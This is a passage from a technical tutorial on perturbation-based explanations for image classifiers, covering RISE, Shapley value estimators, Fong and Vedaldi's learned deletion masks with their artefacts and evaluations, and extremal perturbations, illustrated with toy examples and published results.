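Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) used RISE to check other heatmaps in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained four kinds of network to recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers from 64 × 64 maps that mark each chip as working or defective. They first paired each network with a heatmap method suited to its design. Grad-CAM gave deletion areas between 0.432 and 0.525 on three of the networks. Attention rollout, which traces how a transformer network passes information between parts of an image, gave 0.211 on the fourth. RISE gave about 0.1 on all four.

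The large gap between the networks therefore came mostly from the heatmap methods. Without RISE, someone could have concluded that three of the networks rely on evidence that is hard to locate. For one of them, Grad-CAM had only a 2 × 2 grid, so it could hardly locate anything. These deletion tests replaced pixels with zeros. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, the ranking of the networks reversed, so the result depends on the fill.

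### Shapley values as averaged occlusion

The patches of a completely hidden image can be uncovered one at a time in many different orders. In each order, a patch gets credit for the rise in the score when it appears. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

The sky never changes the toy classifier's score, so only the order of a, b and c matters:

| Order of uncovering | Patch that raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9 |
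|---|---|
| a, b, c | c |
| b, a, c | c |
| a, c, b | c |
| b, c, a | c |
| c, a, b | a |
| c, b, a | b |

The head gets the full 0.8 in four of the six orders, so its value is 4/6 × 0.8 = 0.533. Each wing gets it in one order, which gives 0.133, and the sky gets 0. The four values add up to 0.8, which is the score of the whole image minus the score of the hidden one.

The same average can be written over sets. Let v(S) be the score when only the patches in S are visible, and let n be the number of patches. Then

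φ_i = Σ_S |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over all sets that do not contain patch i. The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the patches in S come before i.

Ordinary occlusion is the term of this sum in which S contains every patch except i. The bracket is then R_i, the drop from hiding patch i alone, and its weight is 1/n, or a quarter in the toy classifier. This term is 0 for a wing, so the wing's Shapley value of 0.133 comes entirely from sets in which the other wing is hidden. The term with S empty also has weight 1/n, and it measures the effect of revealing patch i when all other patches are hidden.

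Samek and colleagues note that hiding one feature at a time already gives the Shapley values if the score is a sum of separate contributions, one per feature. Any difference between the occlusion map and the Shapley map is therefore a sign of interactions, which are effects that several patches have only in combination. In the two-input network of Shrikumar and colleagues, occlusion gives both inputs 0, but each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

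Shapley values are the only way of dividing the score that meets four conditions. The values must add up to the total change, patches with identical effects must get equal values, a patch that never has an effect must get zero, and the values for a sum of two scores must be the sums of the values for each. RISE does not meet the first condition. If we turn its toy values into differences by subtracting the average score with a patch hidden from the average with it visible, we get 0.6 for the head, 0.2 for each wing and 0 for the sky, which add up to 1.0 instead of the total change of 0.8. RISE and Shapley values still rank the toy patches in the same order, which has the best deletion and insertion areas in the first section's table.

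### The cost of exact values

The formula uses the score of every set of patches, and each additional patch doubles the number of sets. A 4 × 4 grid has 2^16 = 65,536 sets, which would take under three minutes to score at 400 runs a second. A 5 × 5 grid would take about 23 hours and a 6 × 6 grid more than five years.

Researchers therefore use 4 × 4 grids when they want exact values for testing approximations. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) does this with small photographs from CIFAR-10, using grey as the fill and the logit of the predicted class as the score.

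The simplest approximation, permutation sampling, draws some orders at random and averages the credits. In the toy classifier, a wing's credit is 0.8 in one order out of six and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is about 0.3. After 100 random orders, the estimate of 0.133 has a standard error of 0.03. Making that error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many orders.

KernelSHAP draws random sets of patches and fits a model in which each visible patch adds a fixed amount to the score. If the sets are weighted correctly, these amounts approach the Shapley values as the sample grows to include every set.

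### Pairing each mask with its opposite

Both approaches improve if every random mask comes with its complement, which shows exactly the patches that the mask hides. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. They split the score into two parts:

v(S) = ½[v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] + ½[v(S) + v(Sᶜ)],

where Sᶜ is the complement of S. The second part has the same value for a mask and its complement, and it contributes nothing to the Shapley values. To see this, take any order and reverse it. The patches that came after patch i now come before it, so whatever the second part rises by when i appears in one order, it falls by in the other, and the two cancel. Measuring a mask together with its complement isolates the first part, which is the only one that matters.

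*Shapley Values* (2025) proves that a single order and its reverse give the exact values if patches interact only in pairs. The toy classifier doesn't meet this condition because its head and two wings interact as a group of three. The order a, b, c and its reverse would give 0.4 to c, 0.4 to b and nothing to a.

Real image networks seem to violate this assumption by a wide margin. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a method that treats all interactions among five or more features as zero. It was very accurate on most of the models built from decision trees, but much less so on a vision transformer and a language model. A separate estimate confirmed that these interactions are substantial in the deep networks.

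### Accuracy after a few hundred runs

In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) compared seven estimators on tasks that include a vision transformer with 16 patches. The error below is the squared error of the estimated values divided by the sum of the squared true values, averaged over 30 images with a geometric mean.

| Estimator | 256 runs | 512 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.16 | 0.070 |
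| KernelSHAP, unpaired | 0.13 | 0.059 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.048 | 0.021 |
| OddSHAP | 0.034 | 0.013 |
| ShapleyOG | 0.025 | 0.0056 |

An error of 0.16 means the map is typically off by 40% of its overall size, since the square root of 0.16 is 0.4. An error of 0.0056 means about 7%. LeverageSHAP fits the same additive model as KernelSHAP but draws masks in complementary pairs and never repeats one. OddSHAP, the estimator of Fumagalli and colleagues, adds the interactions that appear strongest. ShapleyOG also chooses its masks as it goes, using a statistical model of the scores so far to pick the pair that should most reduce its uncertainty about the Shapley values.

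Choosing masks takes time too. ShapleyOG gave the most accurate values for a given total time when each run of the network took a tenth of a second or more, but OddSHAP was quicker when each run took a hundredth of a second. VGG16 is faster still, at 400 runs a second, so OddSHAP, the simpler estimator, is probably the better choice for an ordinary image classifier.

Even these methods take a lot of computation for much longer inputs. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) divides credit between the words of a question and the pieces of a picture, which together can number in the thousands. It describes FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict the Shapley values directly. Each new heatmap then takes little computation, but it can be wrong because it is the second network's prediction.

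### Redundancy, resolution and nearly empty images

RISE and Shapley values differ in how well they detect evidence spread over many patches. Suppose any one of ten patches is enough for the prediction, so the score falls only when all ten are hidden. A RISE grid hides all ten with probability 1/2^10, or about 1 in 1,000, so 4,000 masks would include only about four such cases. Shapley values give equal weight to every number of visible patches, from none to all. If we uncover the patches in a random order and stop at a random point, all ten are still hidden in one case out of eleven.

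About a tenth of the images used to estimate Shapley values show less than a tenth of the picture. The network's outputs for such nearly empty images may depend more on the fill than on the few patches that remain. RISE mostly uses images that are about half covered, though these are still unlike photographs.

Both methods produce coarse maps. In a 224-pixel image, a RISE cell is 32 pixels wide and a patch in a 4 × 4 Shapley grid is 56. RISE's random shifts smooth the map but don't separate details much smaller than a cell. Finer grids need more runs, and hiding a single small patch changes the score less, so noise obscures more of the signal. The sliding square has no sampling noise, so running it twice gives the same map.

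The sliding square's values are also easier to check. If its heatmap shows a drop of 0.3 at some place, anyone can cover that place and see the score fall by that amount. No single test like this gives a wing's Shapley value of 0.133, because hiding a wing in the toy classifier lowers the score by either 0 or 0.8, depending on what else is hidden. A patch that always added exactly 0.133, whatever else was hidden, would have the same colour on the heatmap as the wing.

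## Meaningful perturbation: learning the mask that destroys the prediction

RISE and Shapley values average over many masks. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) instead searched for a single mask, the smallest that stops the network from recognising the object. They started from a rough mask and improved it by gradient descent, the procedure also used to train neural networks. The resulting region can have any shape and can include separate parts of the picture that matter only together.

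### An explanation as a testable rule

Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model responds to certain inputs. For a classifier that detects robins, one such rule is that the output is positive exactly when the picture shows a robin. Another is that rotating the picture does not change the output. We can measure how faithful an explanation is by running the model on many pictures and counting how often the rule fails.

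A rule can be perfectly accurate and still useless. Rotating a picture by zero degrees never changes the output, but we learn nothing about the model from this. A rule that holds for all rotations up to 30 degrees is more informative than one that holds up to 10, because the first rule implies the second. Fong and Vedaldi therefore look for the most informative rules that still hold.

For a single picture, the rule is that blurring a particular region destroys the prediction. The region should be small, because blurring the whole picture would also destroy the prediction. In an example from Fong (2020), *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, blurring the learned region of a photograph of a flute lowers the probability of "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007. Anyone with the network can repeat this test. It confirms that blurring the region is enough to destroy the prediction, but not that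 the region is the smallest or only one that would work.

### What a gradient map leaves out

An older way to explain a prediction is a gradient map, which shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Fong and Vedaldi show what is wrong with this using the simplest possible classifier, a weighted sum of the pixels:

f(x) = w·x + b.

Its gradient is w for every image x. The heatmap is therefore the same for every image, including an entirely black one, so it cannot show which parts of a particular image mattered.

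If we multiply each pixel by a mask value, the score becomes f(m·x). Its derivative with respect to the mask at m = 1, where the whole image is visible, is w times x, pixel by pixel. With three pixels, weights w = (3, 3, −1) and image x = (0, 1, 1), the gradient map is (3, 3, −1) and the mask derivative is (0, 3, −1). The first pixel's mask derivative is zero because the pixel is black and so added nothing to the score.

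For this classifier, the mask derivative equals the occlusion drop R_i with a black fill, so it also depends on the fill. With a white fill (a value of 1), the drops would be (−3, 0, 0), and only the first pixel would appear to matter.

In a real network, the derivative at m = 1 measures only the effect of dimming a pixel very slightly, so it can miss inputs that the output depends on. For example, Shrikumar and colleagues describe a two-input network whose output stops growing once its inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, the mask derivative is zero for each, just like the ordinary gradient. The mask has to remove a substantial part of the input before the output changes.

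### Constant, noise and blur

Fong and Vedaldi wanted deletion to resemble something that could happen to a photograph, and they tried three fills. Two of them fit the usual formula m·x + (1 − m)·r, where r is either an average colour or a random value drawn separately for each pixel. The third is blur, which turns pixel u into

Σ_v g(v − u)·x(v),

where g is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) set of weights of width σ·(1 − m(u)), and m(u) is the mask value at u.

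The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A mask value of 1 sets the blur width to zero, leaving the pixel unchanged, while a value of 0 gives the full width σ, which is 10 pixels in the paper. The paper's printed formula uses m(u) instead of 1 − m(u), so it would blur the pixels that the other two fills leave unchanged.

Blurring removes fine detail but leaves broad areas of colour. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), who worked on the same problem in parallel, point out in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* that blurring therefore removes little evidence from pictures of mountains or a seashore.

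### Two games and their objectives

Let f be the probability of the target class and Φ(x; m) the image after applying the mask. The deletion game is the minimisation

min_m λ·‖1 − m‖₁ + f(Φ(x; m)).

The first term adds up how much the mask hides, and the second is the remaining score. The preservation game reverses both:

min_m λ·‖m‖₁ − f(Φ(x; m)).

The weight λ sets the penalty per unit of area, measured in units of score. In the toy classifier, which needs the head c and at least one of the wings a and b, the deletion game's loss is λ + 0.1 for hiding c, 2λ + 0.1 for hiding both wings and 0.9 for hiding nothing. It therefore returns {c} if λ is below 0.8 and hides nothing if λ is above 0.8. The preservation game returns the head and one wing only if λ is below 0.4. Above 0.4 it keeps nothing, because the penalty for two patches is more than the 0.8 they add to the score. With λ = 0.5, the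 deletion game still finds the head, but the preservation game returns an empty mask. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes this weight by fixing the area in advance.

Dabkowski and Gal ran both games on a photograph of seals. The preserved region contains little more than part of one seal's face with its whiskers, yet the network classifies it as a seal with over 90% confidence. The deleted region is much larger because it has to remove the evidence for every seal in the picture.

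In the *Supplementary Materials* to their paper, Fong and Vedaldi judge by eye that deletion gives better heatmaps than preservation. A picture nearly always contains some evidence for the class that a mask can delete. But if the network barely recognises the object, a preservation mask may be able to raise the score only by introducing false evidence. Some of their preservation runs also did not converge on a mask.

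### Masks that fool the network

Applied directly, the deletion objective often produces masks that don't explain the prediction. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask has fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it has sharp marks in the sky when it should have deleted a pole. Both altered photographs made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, give the wrong answer. These are mask artefacts, because the pattern changes the score without removing the object. Dabkowski and Gal produced a subtler mask that makes an almost invisible change to a photograph of a tabby cat but stops the network from recognising the cat.

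Such masks resemble adversarial examples, images with tiny changes designed to make a network fail. A full-resolution mask has 50,176 values to adjust, so many small effects can add up. Suppose 25,000 pixels each lower the logit by 0.0004 when the mask moves them 2% of the way towards the fill. Together they lower it by 10, enough to destroy almost any prediction. The area term counts this as 25,000 × 0.02 = 500 hidden pixels, the same as a solid square about 22 pixels wide. It therefore doesn't favour the square over the faint pattern, even though a person could interpret only the square.

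Fong and Vedaldi found artefacts especially common with the constant and noise fills, which allow sharp contrasts, so they chose blur. They then added three further restrictions:

- **Low resolution.** The search adjusts only 28 × 28 = 784 values. Each controls a block of about 8 × 8 pixels, so the mask cannot adjust single pixels.
- **Total variation.** This penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the power β = 3. A drop from 1 to 0 in a single step contributes 1, while the same drop in four equal steps contributes 4 × 0.25³ = 0.0625. Gradual edges are therefore much cheaper than sharp ones.
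- **Jitter.** The image shifts by a few random pixels at every step. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the pixels then fails, while a blurred patch over a face still works.

The full objective is

min_m λ₁·‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂·Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖_β^β + E_τ[ f(Φ(x shifted by τ; M)) ],

where ∇m(u) contains the differences between cell u and its neighbours, M is the mask after enlargement to the size of the image, and E_τ is the average over random shifts τ.

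The total variation penalty alone did not prevent artefacts. According to the reported settings, the marks in the sky appeared with the penalty at the same strength as in the final method, but with a constant fill. Covert and colleagues describe the added restrictions as key to producing visually compelling explanations. A smooth mask is easier to look at, but its appearance doesn't show whether the artefacts are gone.

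Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, provide numbers that help to check this. They ran the 2017 method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG19, using masks of several resolutions:

| Mask resolution | Deletion area (low is good) | Insertion area (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 0.048 | 0.416 |
| 112 × 112 | 0.073 | 0.438 |
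| 28 × 28 | 0.106 | 0.534 |
| 14 × 14 | 0.175 | 0.565 |

The finest masks destroy the prediction fastest, but restoring the pixels they select recovers it least. This is what we would expect if fine masks work partly by introducing artefacts. But some of the difference arises because coarse masks restore larger pieces of the picture with more of their context, as Qi and colleagues note.

A second test avoids this problem by keeping the resolution at 224 × 224. Qi and colleagues removed the total variation penalty from their method, I-GOS, a later version of the same search. The deletion area improved slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031, but the insertion area worsened from 0.525 to 0.371. A good deletion score is therefore weak evidence for a learned mask, because the search minimises nearly the same quantity and an artefact can also score well.

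### The search, step by step

The default version explains the probability that GoogLeNet gives to one class:

1. Blur a disc at the centre of the image, and increase its radius in steps of 5 pixels until the score has fallen at least 99% of the way to that of a completely blurred image. Soften the edge of the disc and shrink it to 28 × 28 to get the starting mask.
2. Enlarge the mask eightfold to 224 × 224 and smooth it with a Gaussian of width 5.
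3. Shift the image relative to the mask by a random whole number of pixels, at most 3.
4. Blur the image according to the mask and run the network.
5. Compute the derivative of the objective with respect to each of the 784 mask values. Move each value a little in the direction that lowers the objective, keeping it between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until 300 steps are complete.

The heatmap is 1 minus the final mask, so bright areas are the deleted ones. Step 5 needs the network's gradients, but the search takes far fewer runs of the network than RISE. Qi and colleagues measured about 15 seconds per image for a 28 × 28 mask on ResNet50, with a search of up to 500 steps, compared with 62 seconds for RISE on the same graphics card.

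Starting from a disc that already destroys the prediction helps when evidence is redundant. In the two-input network, a search that starts with both inputs visible gets no signal from the score and doesn't move. If it starts with both hidden, restoring either one raises the score, so the search can detect that both matter.

The default weights are λ₁ = 0.0001 for area and λ₂ = 0.01 for total variation. Hiding all 784 cells would therefore add an area penalty of only 0.078. A sharp-edged hole of 5 × 5 cells has an area penalty of 0.0025, but its 20 cell edges add a total variation penalty of 0.2, which is 80 times as large. In practice, the total variation penalty affects the mask's shape far more than the area penalty does, and it strongly favours broad, soft blobs.

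### Experiments on GoogLeNet

Some masks revealed associations that a person would not expect. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask deleted a spoon and left the jar of sauce alone. Fong and Vedaldi checked this by blurring a box over each object, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more. They suggest that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they looked at.

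In a photograph of a truck, the learned mask covered the upper half of the vehicle. Another heatmap method, contrastive excitation backprop, which passes a signal backwards through the network, also highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box over the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply. The bumper therefore did not support the prediction, at least when the rest of the truck was visible.

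To test whether the masks had merely adapted to the blur, Fong and Vedaldi smoothed them further, thresholded them into plain regions and applied them to 5,000 images with each of the three fills. The scores fell quickly with every fill. This is good evidence against artefacts that depend on fine detail or on one particular fill, but all the tests used the network the masks had been optimised for.

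They also compared how tightly different heatmaps locate the region that the prediction depends on. For each heatmap, they kept the values above a threshold, drew the smallest box around them and blurred the image inside it. They repeated this for a range of thresholds and recorded the smallest box that removed 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the score. Learned masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels. The comparison favours them somewhat, because they were the only heatmaps optimised to lower the same network's score by blurring.

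#### Eyes and feet

The masks seemed to cover animals' faces more often than their feet, so Fong and Vedaldi tested this on 3,558 photographs from 76 animal classes with marked eyes and feet. They averaged the mask over a 5 × 5 window at each mark. In all 76 classes, the mask hid the eyes more than the feet. The supplement gives the ratio of the average mask value at the feet to that at the eyes, so a high number means that the eyes were hidden much more:

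| Animals | Classes | Feet-to-eyes ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Small mammals | 3 | 4.03 |
| Dogs | 8 | 3.70 |
| Medium mammals | 14 | 3.49 |
| Birds | 21 | 3.03 |
| Large mammals | 23 | 2.53 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 7 | 1.96 |

The ratio varies widely between classes. It is 3.82 for tigers but only 1.07 for bison, so the network seems to rely about equally on a bison's eyes and feet.

The feet's position may explain part of this result. The search starts from a disc at the centre of the picture, and feet are often near the bottom edge, where the mask starts at 1. Opening a separate hole there also increases the smoothness penalty. Sliding a small square over the same photographs would have shown whether the feet matter as little as the masks suggest.

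#### Adversarial images

Fong and Vedaldi also applied the method to adversarial images, and the masks looked abnormal. They trained a second network, AlexNet, to distinguish normal from adversarial images using only the masks. Trained on 4,000 examples and tested on 1,000, it was right 93.6% of the time, much more often than when it used other types of heatmap. They tested it against one standard attack, which was not designed to evade the detector.

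Applying the learned mask to an adversarial image restored the network's original answer in 40.64% of 5,000 cases. Blurring removes some adversarial noise wherever it is applied, so the recovery does not prove that the mask located the noise that caused the error. A randomly placed mask of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

### Good at boxes, poor at pointing

Two standard tests compare heatmaps with human labels. In the localisation test, a program draws a box around the bright part of the heatmap. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the labelled box is more than half of the total area the two cover. Fong and Vedaldi tried three ways of deciding which part is bright, using about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran the second test, the pointing game, on about 20,000 photographs from COCO. "Difficult" images are those where the named class fills less than a quarter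 of the picture and at least one other class is present.

| Method | Localisation error, % (low is good) | Pointing, all images, % | Pointing, difficult images, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 43.1–44.0 | 37.49 | 30.64 |
| Sliding square | 48.6–51.2 | 44.50 | 36.45 |
| Gradient | 41.7–46.0 | 36.40 | 28.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.5–48.1 | 41.10 | 30.59 |
| Excitation backprop | 38.7–46.1 | 41.78 | 32.73 |

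Learned masks beat the sliding square at localisation for every way of drawing the box, but they score seven percentage points lower at pointing. Even the localisation result is modest, since the sliding square does worse than a box placed without looking at the image. Dabkowski and Gal report an error of 46.3% for a fixed central box that covers half the picture.

The masks in this table also differ from the default ones. To make them cover more of the object in the localisation test, Fong and Vedaldi minimised the scores of the five most probable classes together and changed the penalties. The default masks, which explain a single class, have errors of 46.0% to 48.4%. These are lower than the sliding square's errors for each way of drawing the box, but no lower than the centre box's.

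Fong and Vedaldi did not expect to do well on the localisation or pointing tests, because the deletion game searches for the smallest decisive part of the picture, which may not belong to the object. Fong's example is a classifier that recognises dumbbells by the arms holding them. Even when the decisive part lies on the object, if it is small, the box around it is too small for localisation. Its size should not matter for pointing, where any spot on the object counts.

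Fong and Vedaldi think the pointing result arose because the area and smoothness penalties prevent the search from forming a clear mask over small objects, which are common in COCO. To test whether the idea itself was at fault, they tried two variants of occlusion. Sliding a soft-edged, blurred circle over the image scored 45.41%, slightly better than the grey square. Blurring circles of many sizes and picking the smallest of the most effective ones scored 42.31%. Both beat the learned mask, so they conclude that blurring and looking for small decisive regions are sound, and that the problem is in their implementation.

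The way ties are handled probably also contributes. Mask values cannot go below 0, so many pixels can tie for the most important, and Fong and Vedaldi used the average position of the tied pixels. If the mask fully deletes two dogs standing apart, that average may lie on the grass between them.

### Does the search find the smallest region?

Gradient descent can stop at a mask that no small change would improve, even if a very different mask would be better. Qi and colleagues show that this happens with the 2017 method. With the penalty weights that suited that method best, its masks had an average objective of 0.335, while I-GOS found masks with an average of 0.224 (lower is better). I-GOS follows gradients averaged along a path towards a completely blurred image instead of the gradient at the current mask. In one of their examples, the 2017 method's mask covers a person in a photograph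 of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, and in another it covers the grass around an impala. A reader could wrongly conclude that the network relies on the person or the grass.

The result also depends on settings that have nothing to do with the network. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied the blur width, the number of steps and the random starting mask on 1,735 photographs, and all three changed the heatmaps. The insertion score varied 74 times as much with the number of steps as with the starting mask, and 16.6 times as much with the blur width as with the starting mask. The figure of 74 exaggerates the effect of ordinary choices, because one of the settings was only 10 steps, when the search had barely begun.

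Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks trained to ignore small adversarial changes. The search settled within about 10 steps, and the masks were more consistent. Both results may arise because the search has fewer artefacts to find in a network that is hard to fool with faint patterns. If so, much of the instability on ordinary networks comes from how easily those networks are fooled.

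They also warn that the centred disc strongly biases the search towards one kind of explanation. Starting from random masks removes that bias, but the heatmap then changes between runs. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reduces the choices by dropping both penalties, the jitter and the fixed number of steps. It keeps the 28 × 28 mask and stops when the class probability reaches chance level.

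### Predicting the mask in one run

Dabkowski and Gal avoid a new search for every picture by training a second network to draw the mask. It receives an image and a class, and its training objective combines both games:

λ₁·TV(m) + λ₂·mean(m) − log f(Φ(x; m)) + λ₃·f(Φ(x; 1 − m))^λ₄.

The first two terms keep the mask smooth and small. The third rewards a high probability when only the selected region is visible, and the fourth penalises any probability that remains when that region is removed. For half the training examples the fill was a blurred copy of the image, and for the rest it was a random colour with noise, so the mask-drawing network could not adapt to a single fill.

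Dabkowski and Gal trained a masking model on 250,000 ImageNet photographs for each classifier they wanted to explain. Once trained, the model produced more than 100 masks a second. On GoogLeNet, its localisation error was 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks.

Dabkowski and Gal also introduced a test that uses no mask, to guard against mask artefacts. They cut out the smallest rectangle around the selected region, enlarged it to the size of a full image and ran the classifier on it. The score is log a − log p, where a is the rectangle's share of the picture (counted as at least 0.05) and p is the resulting probability. Lower scores are better. Their masks scored 0.318 on average, close to the 0.284 for boxes drawn by people and much better than the 0.645 for a central box. An artefact such as a swirl on a cup could not produce a good score, because the classifier is given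 an ordinary rectangle of the photograph.

The mask-drawing network is faster than a search but less directly connected to the classifier, because it predicts what a search would find from what it learned on other pictures. When Dabkowski and Gal first trained it using only correct labels, it marked the main object whatever the class. They corrected this by giving it a false label 30% of the time and rewarding an empty mask in those cases. Outlining the named object is evidently a good strategy for this objective and also does well at localisation, so the low error doesn't show that the masks follow the classifier when it relies on something else, such as the spoon in "chocolate sauce". Fong adds that such a network is limited to pictures like those it was trained on.

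### Newer networks and written answers

Researchers still use learned masks, but now mostly with different fills and on different kinds of model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) applies the preservation game to vision transformers and modern convolutional networks. Its fill mixes a blurred copy of the picture with a heavily distorted one. The method minimises the average squared change in the output plus a penalty on mask size, an objective close to the rate-distortion definition of a relevant region.

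One test of the masks kept only the top 10% of pixels and estimated the others from their neighbours, a fill that the search had not used. On one vision transformer, the average probability of the class was 74.2% with these masks, 42.8% with iGOS++, a successor of I-GOS, and 23.7% with extremal perturbations. The 500-step search took 49 seconds per image. A 50-step search took 4.9 seconds and reached 79.6%, so the longer search did not help on this test, possibly because the mask gradually adapts to the fill used during the search.

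Trędowicz and colleagues also measured how much the masks depend on the random starting point. Masks from different random starts on the same network had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 for masks from two different architectures, so the differences between architectures are not just due to randomness in the search. But when the researchers used a cut-off to turn the masks for the class probability into plain regions, the regions from two runs on the same network shared only about 60% of their combined area, so the exact outline of a region is not very reliable.

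For models that write answers to questions about pictures, the first difficulty is choosing the score. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, point out that much of an answer hardly depends on the picture. When LLaVA-1.5, an open model, names Leonardo da Vinci as the painter of a picture, the words "was" and "by" follow from the grammar, and the later pieces of the name follow from its beginning. Xing and colleagues therefore compare the probability of each piece of text given the original image with its probability given a completely blurred one. Their score is the sum of the log-probabilities of only the pieces that depend strongly on the picture.

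A single mask can be optimized for both deletion and preservation, so that removing the region it marks destroys the prediction and keeping only that region preserves it. On counting questions, the masks found for LLaVA-1.5 sometimes covered the right objects when the answer was wrong, and irrelevant parts of the picture when the answer was right. A correct answer with an irrelevant mask may mean that the model guessed from the wording of the question, or that the search stopped at a poor mask. Restarting the search from several random masks would help to tell these apart.

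## Extremal perturbations: the best mask of a fixed size

The region that Fong and Vedaldi's search returns depends on how heavily it penalises area and rough edges. In the toy classifier, raising the area weight λ changes the preservation game's result from two patches to an empty mask. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object that the 2017 objective adds three quantities with no common unit: the network's score, the mask's area and its smoothness. The network doesn't determine how many pixels should count as much as a given amount of score, so there is no clear way to compare masks made with different weights.

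Their replacement fixes the area first and then looks for the highest score. Let f be the score, here the logit of the labelled class, and Φ(x; m) the image with everything outside the mask blurred. For an area a, given as a fraction of the image, the best mask is

m_a = argmax_m f(Φ(x; m)), over smooth masks m of area a.

The second step picks the smallest area whose best mask reaches a chosen score f₀:

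a* = min { a : f(Φ(x; m_a)) ≥ f₀ }.

The mask for a* is the extremal perturbation. In the experiments, f₀ is f(x), the score of the untouched image. In the toy classifier, each patch scores 0.1 on its own, while the head and either wing together score 0.9. The extremal perturbation therefore keeps two patches for any f₀ above 0.1 and up to 0.9, and there is no λ to choose. The two wings are still tied.

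Masks of different sizes can now be compared because only their area differs. A mask limited to 5% of the picture covers part of the fretboard for a banjo and a tusk for an elephant, and larger masks add more of the object. In a porcupine photograph, keeping only the best 15% or so gives a higher logit than the whole picture does. Blurring the best 20% lowers the logit about as far as blurring everything.

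### Sorting the mask to fix its area

Gradient descent needs a penalty that changes smoothly, and a count of the pixels close to 1 changes in jumps. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi instead sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a step of zeros followed by ones, r_a, in which the share of ones is a. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences:

R_a(m) = ‖sort(m) − r_a‖².

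Take a picture with five pixels and a target area of 40%, so that r_a = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1):

| Sorted mask values | Sum | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.00 |

The first three masks have the same sum, so the 2017 area term would be the same for all three. Sorting penalises the uniformly grey mask most, which pushes the search towards masks that either keep or hide each pixel. The penalty pulls the two highest values towards 1 and the other three towards 0, wherever they are in the picture.

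The search maximises f(Φ(x; m)) − λR_a(m), where the weight λ now enforces the target area instead of trading area off against the model's output. It starts at 300 and doubles twice during the 1,600 steps to make the mask meet the target almost exactly. Once the mask does, the penalty is close to zero whatever λ is. A large λ could still influence which mask the search reaches, since the penalty favours the pixels that already have the highest mask values.

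### Smooth masks that are still nearly binary

The area constraint alone would allow masks of scattered single pixels, which could produce the same artefacts as the 2017 method. The 2019 method allows only smooth masks, rather than penalising rough ones. It builds each mask from a coarse grid of values m̄ and spreads each value over the surrounding pixels.

Ordinary smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. No pixel is fully kept any more, which conflicts with the area constraint. Taking a maximum instead of an average avoids this:

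m(u) = max_v k(u − v)·m̄(v),

where k is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and fades outwards. With values of ½, 1 and ½ for k, the same row becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi prove that the result is never lower than m̄ and never changes more steeply than k does.

A maximum depends only on the largest value, so at each pixel only one cell of the grid would receive a gradient. The method therefore uses a smooth maximum, a weighted average that strongly favours large values:

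smax(z₁, …, z_n) = Σ z_i·exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_i/T).

For the values 0.5, 1 and 0, a very large T gives their mean, 0.5. T = 1 gives 0.66, and the paper's setting, T ≈ 1/20, gives almost exactly 1.

Several choices remain, despite the abstract's claim that these devices remove all tunable settings from the optimisation. They include the strength of the blur, the threshold f₀ and the width of k. The width of k also limits how fine a detail the mask can isolate. These settings are at least easier to interpret than the old weights.

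### The claim that no smaller mask would do

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi argue that an extremal mask is informative about many other masks, because every smaller mask must score below f₀. This follows from the definition, provided the search finds the best mask of every area.

In practice, they compute masks for only six areas: 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. If the 10% mask fails and the 20% mask succeeds, the smallest sufficient area could be anywhere between 10% and 20%. This grid may be too coarse for some recent networks. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), Kelly, Chanchal and Blake searched for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the original top class when all other pixels are set to a fixed value. Across 15 networks, the average size ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt model to 25% for an Inception model. Keeping the top class is easier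 than keeping the full logit, so extremal masks for the same networks would probably be larger.

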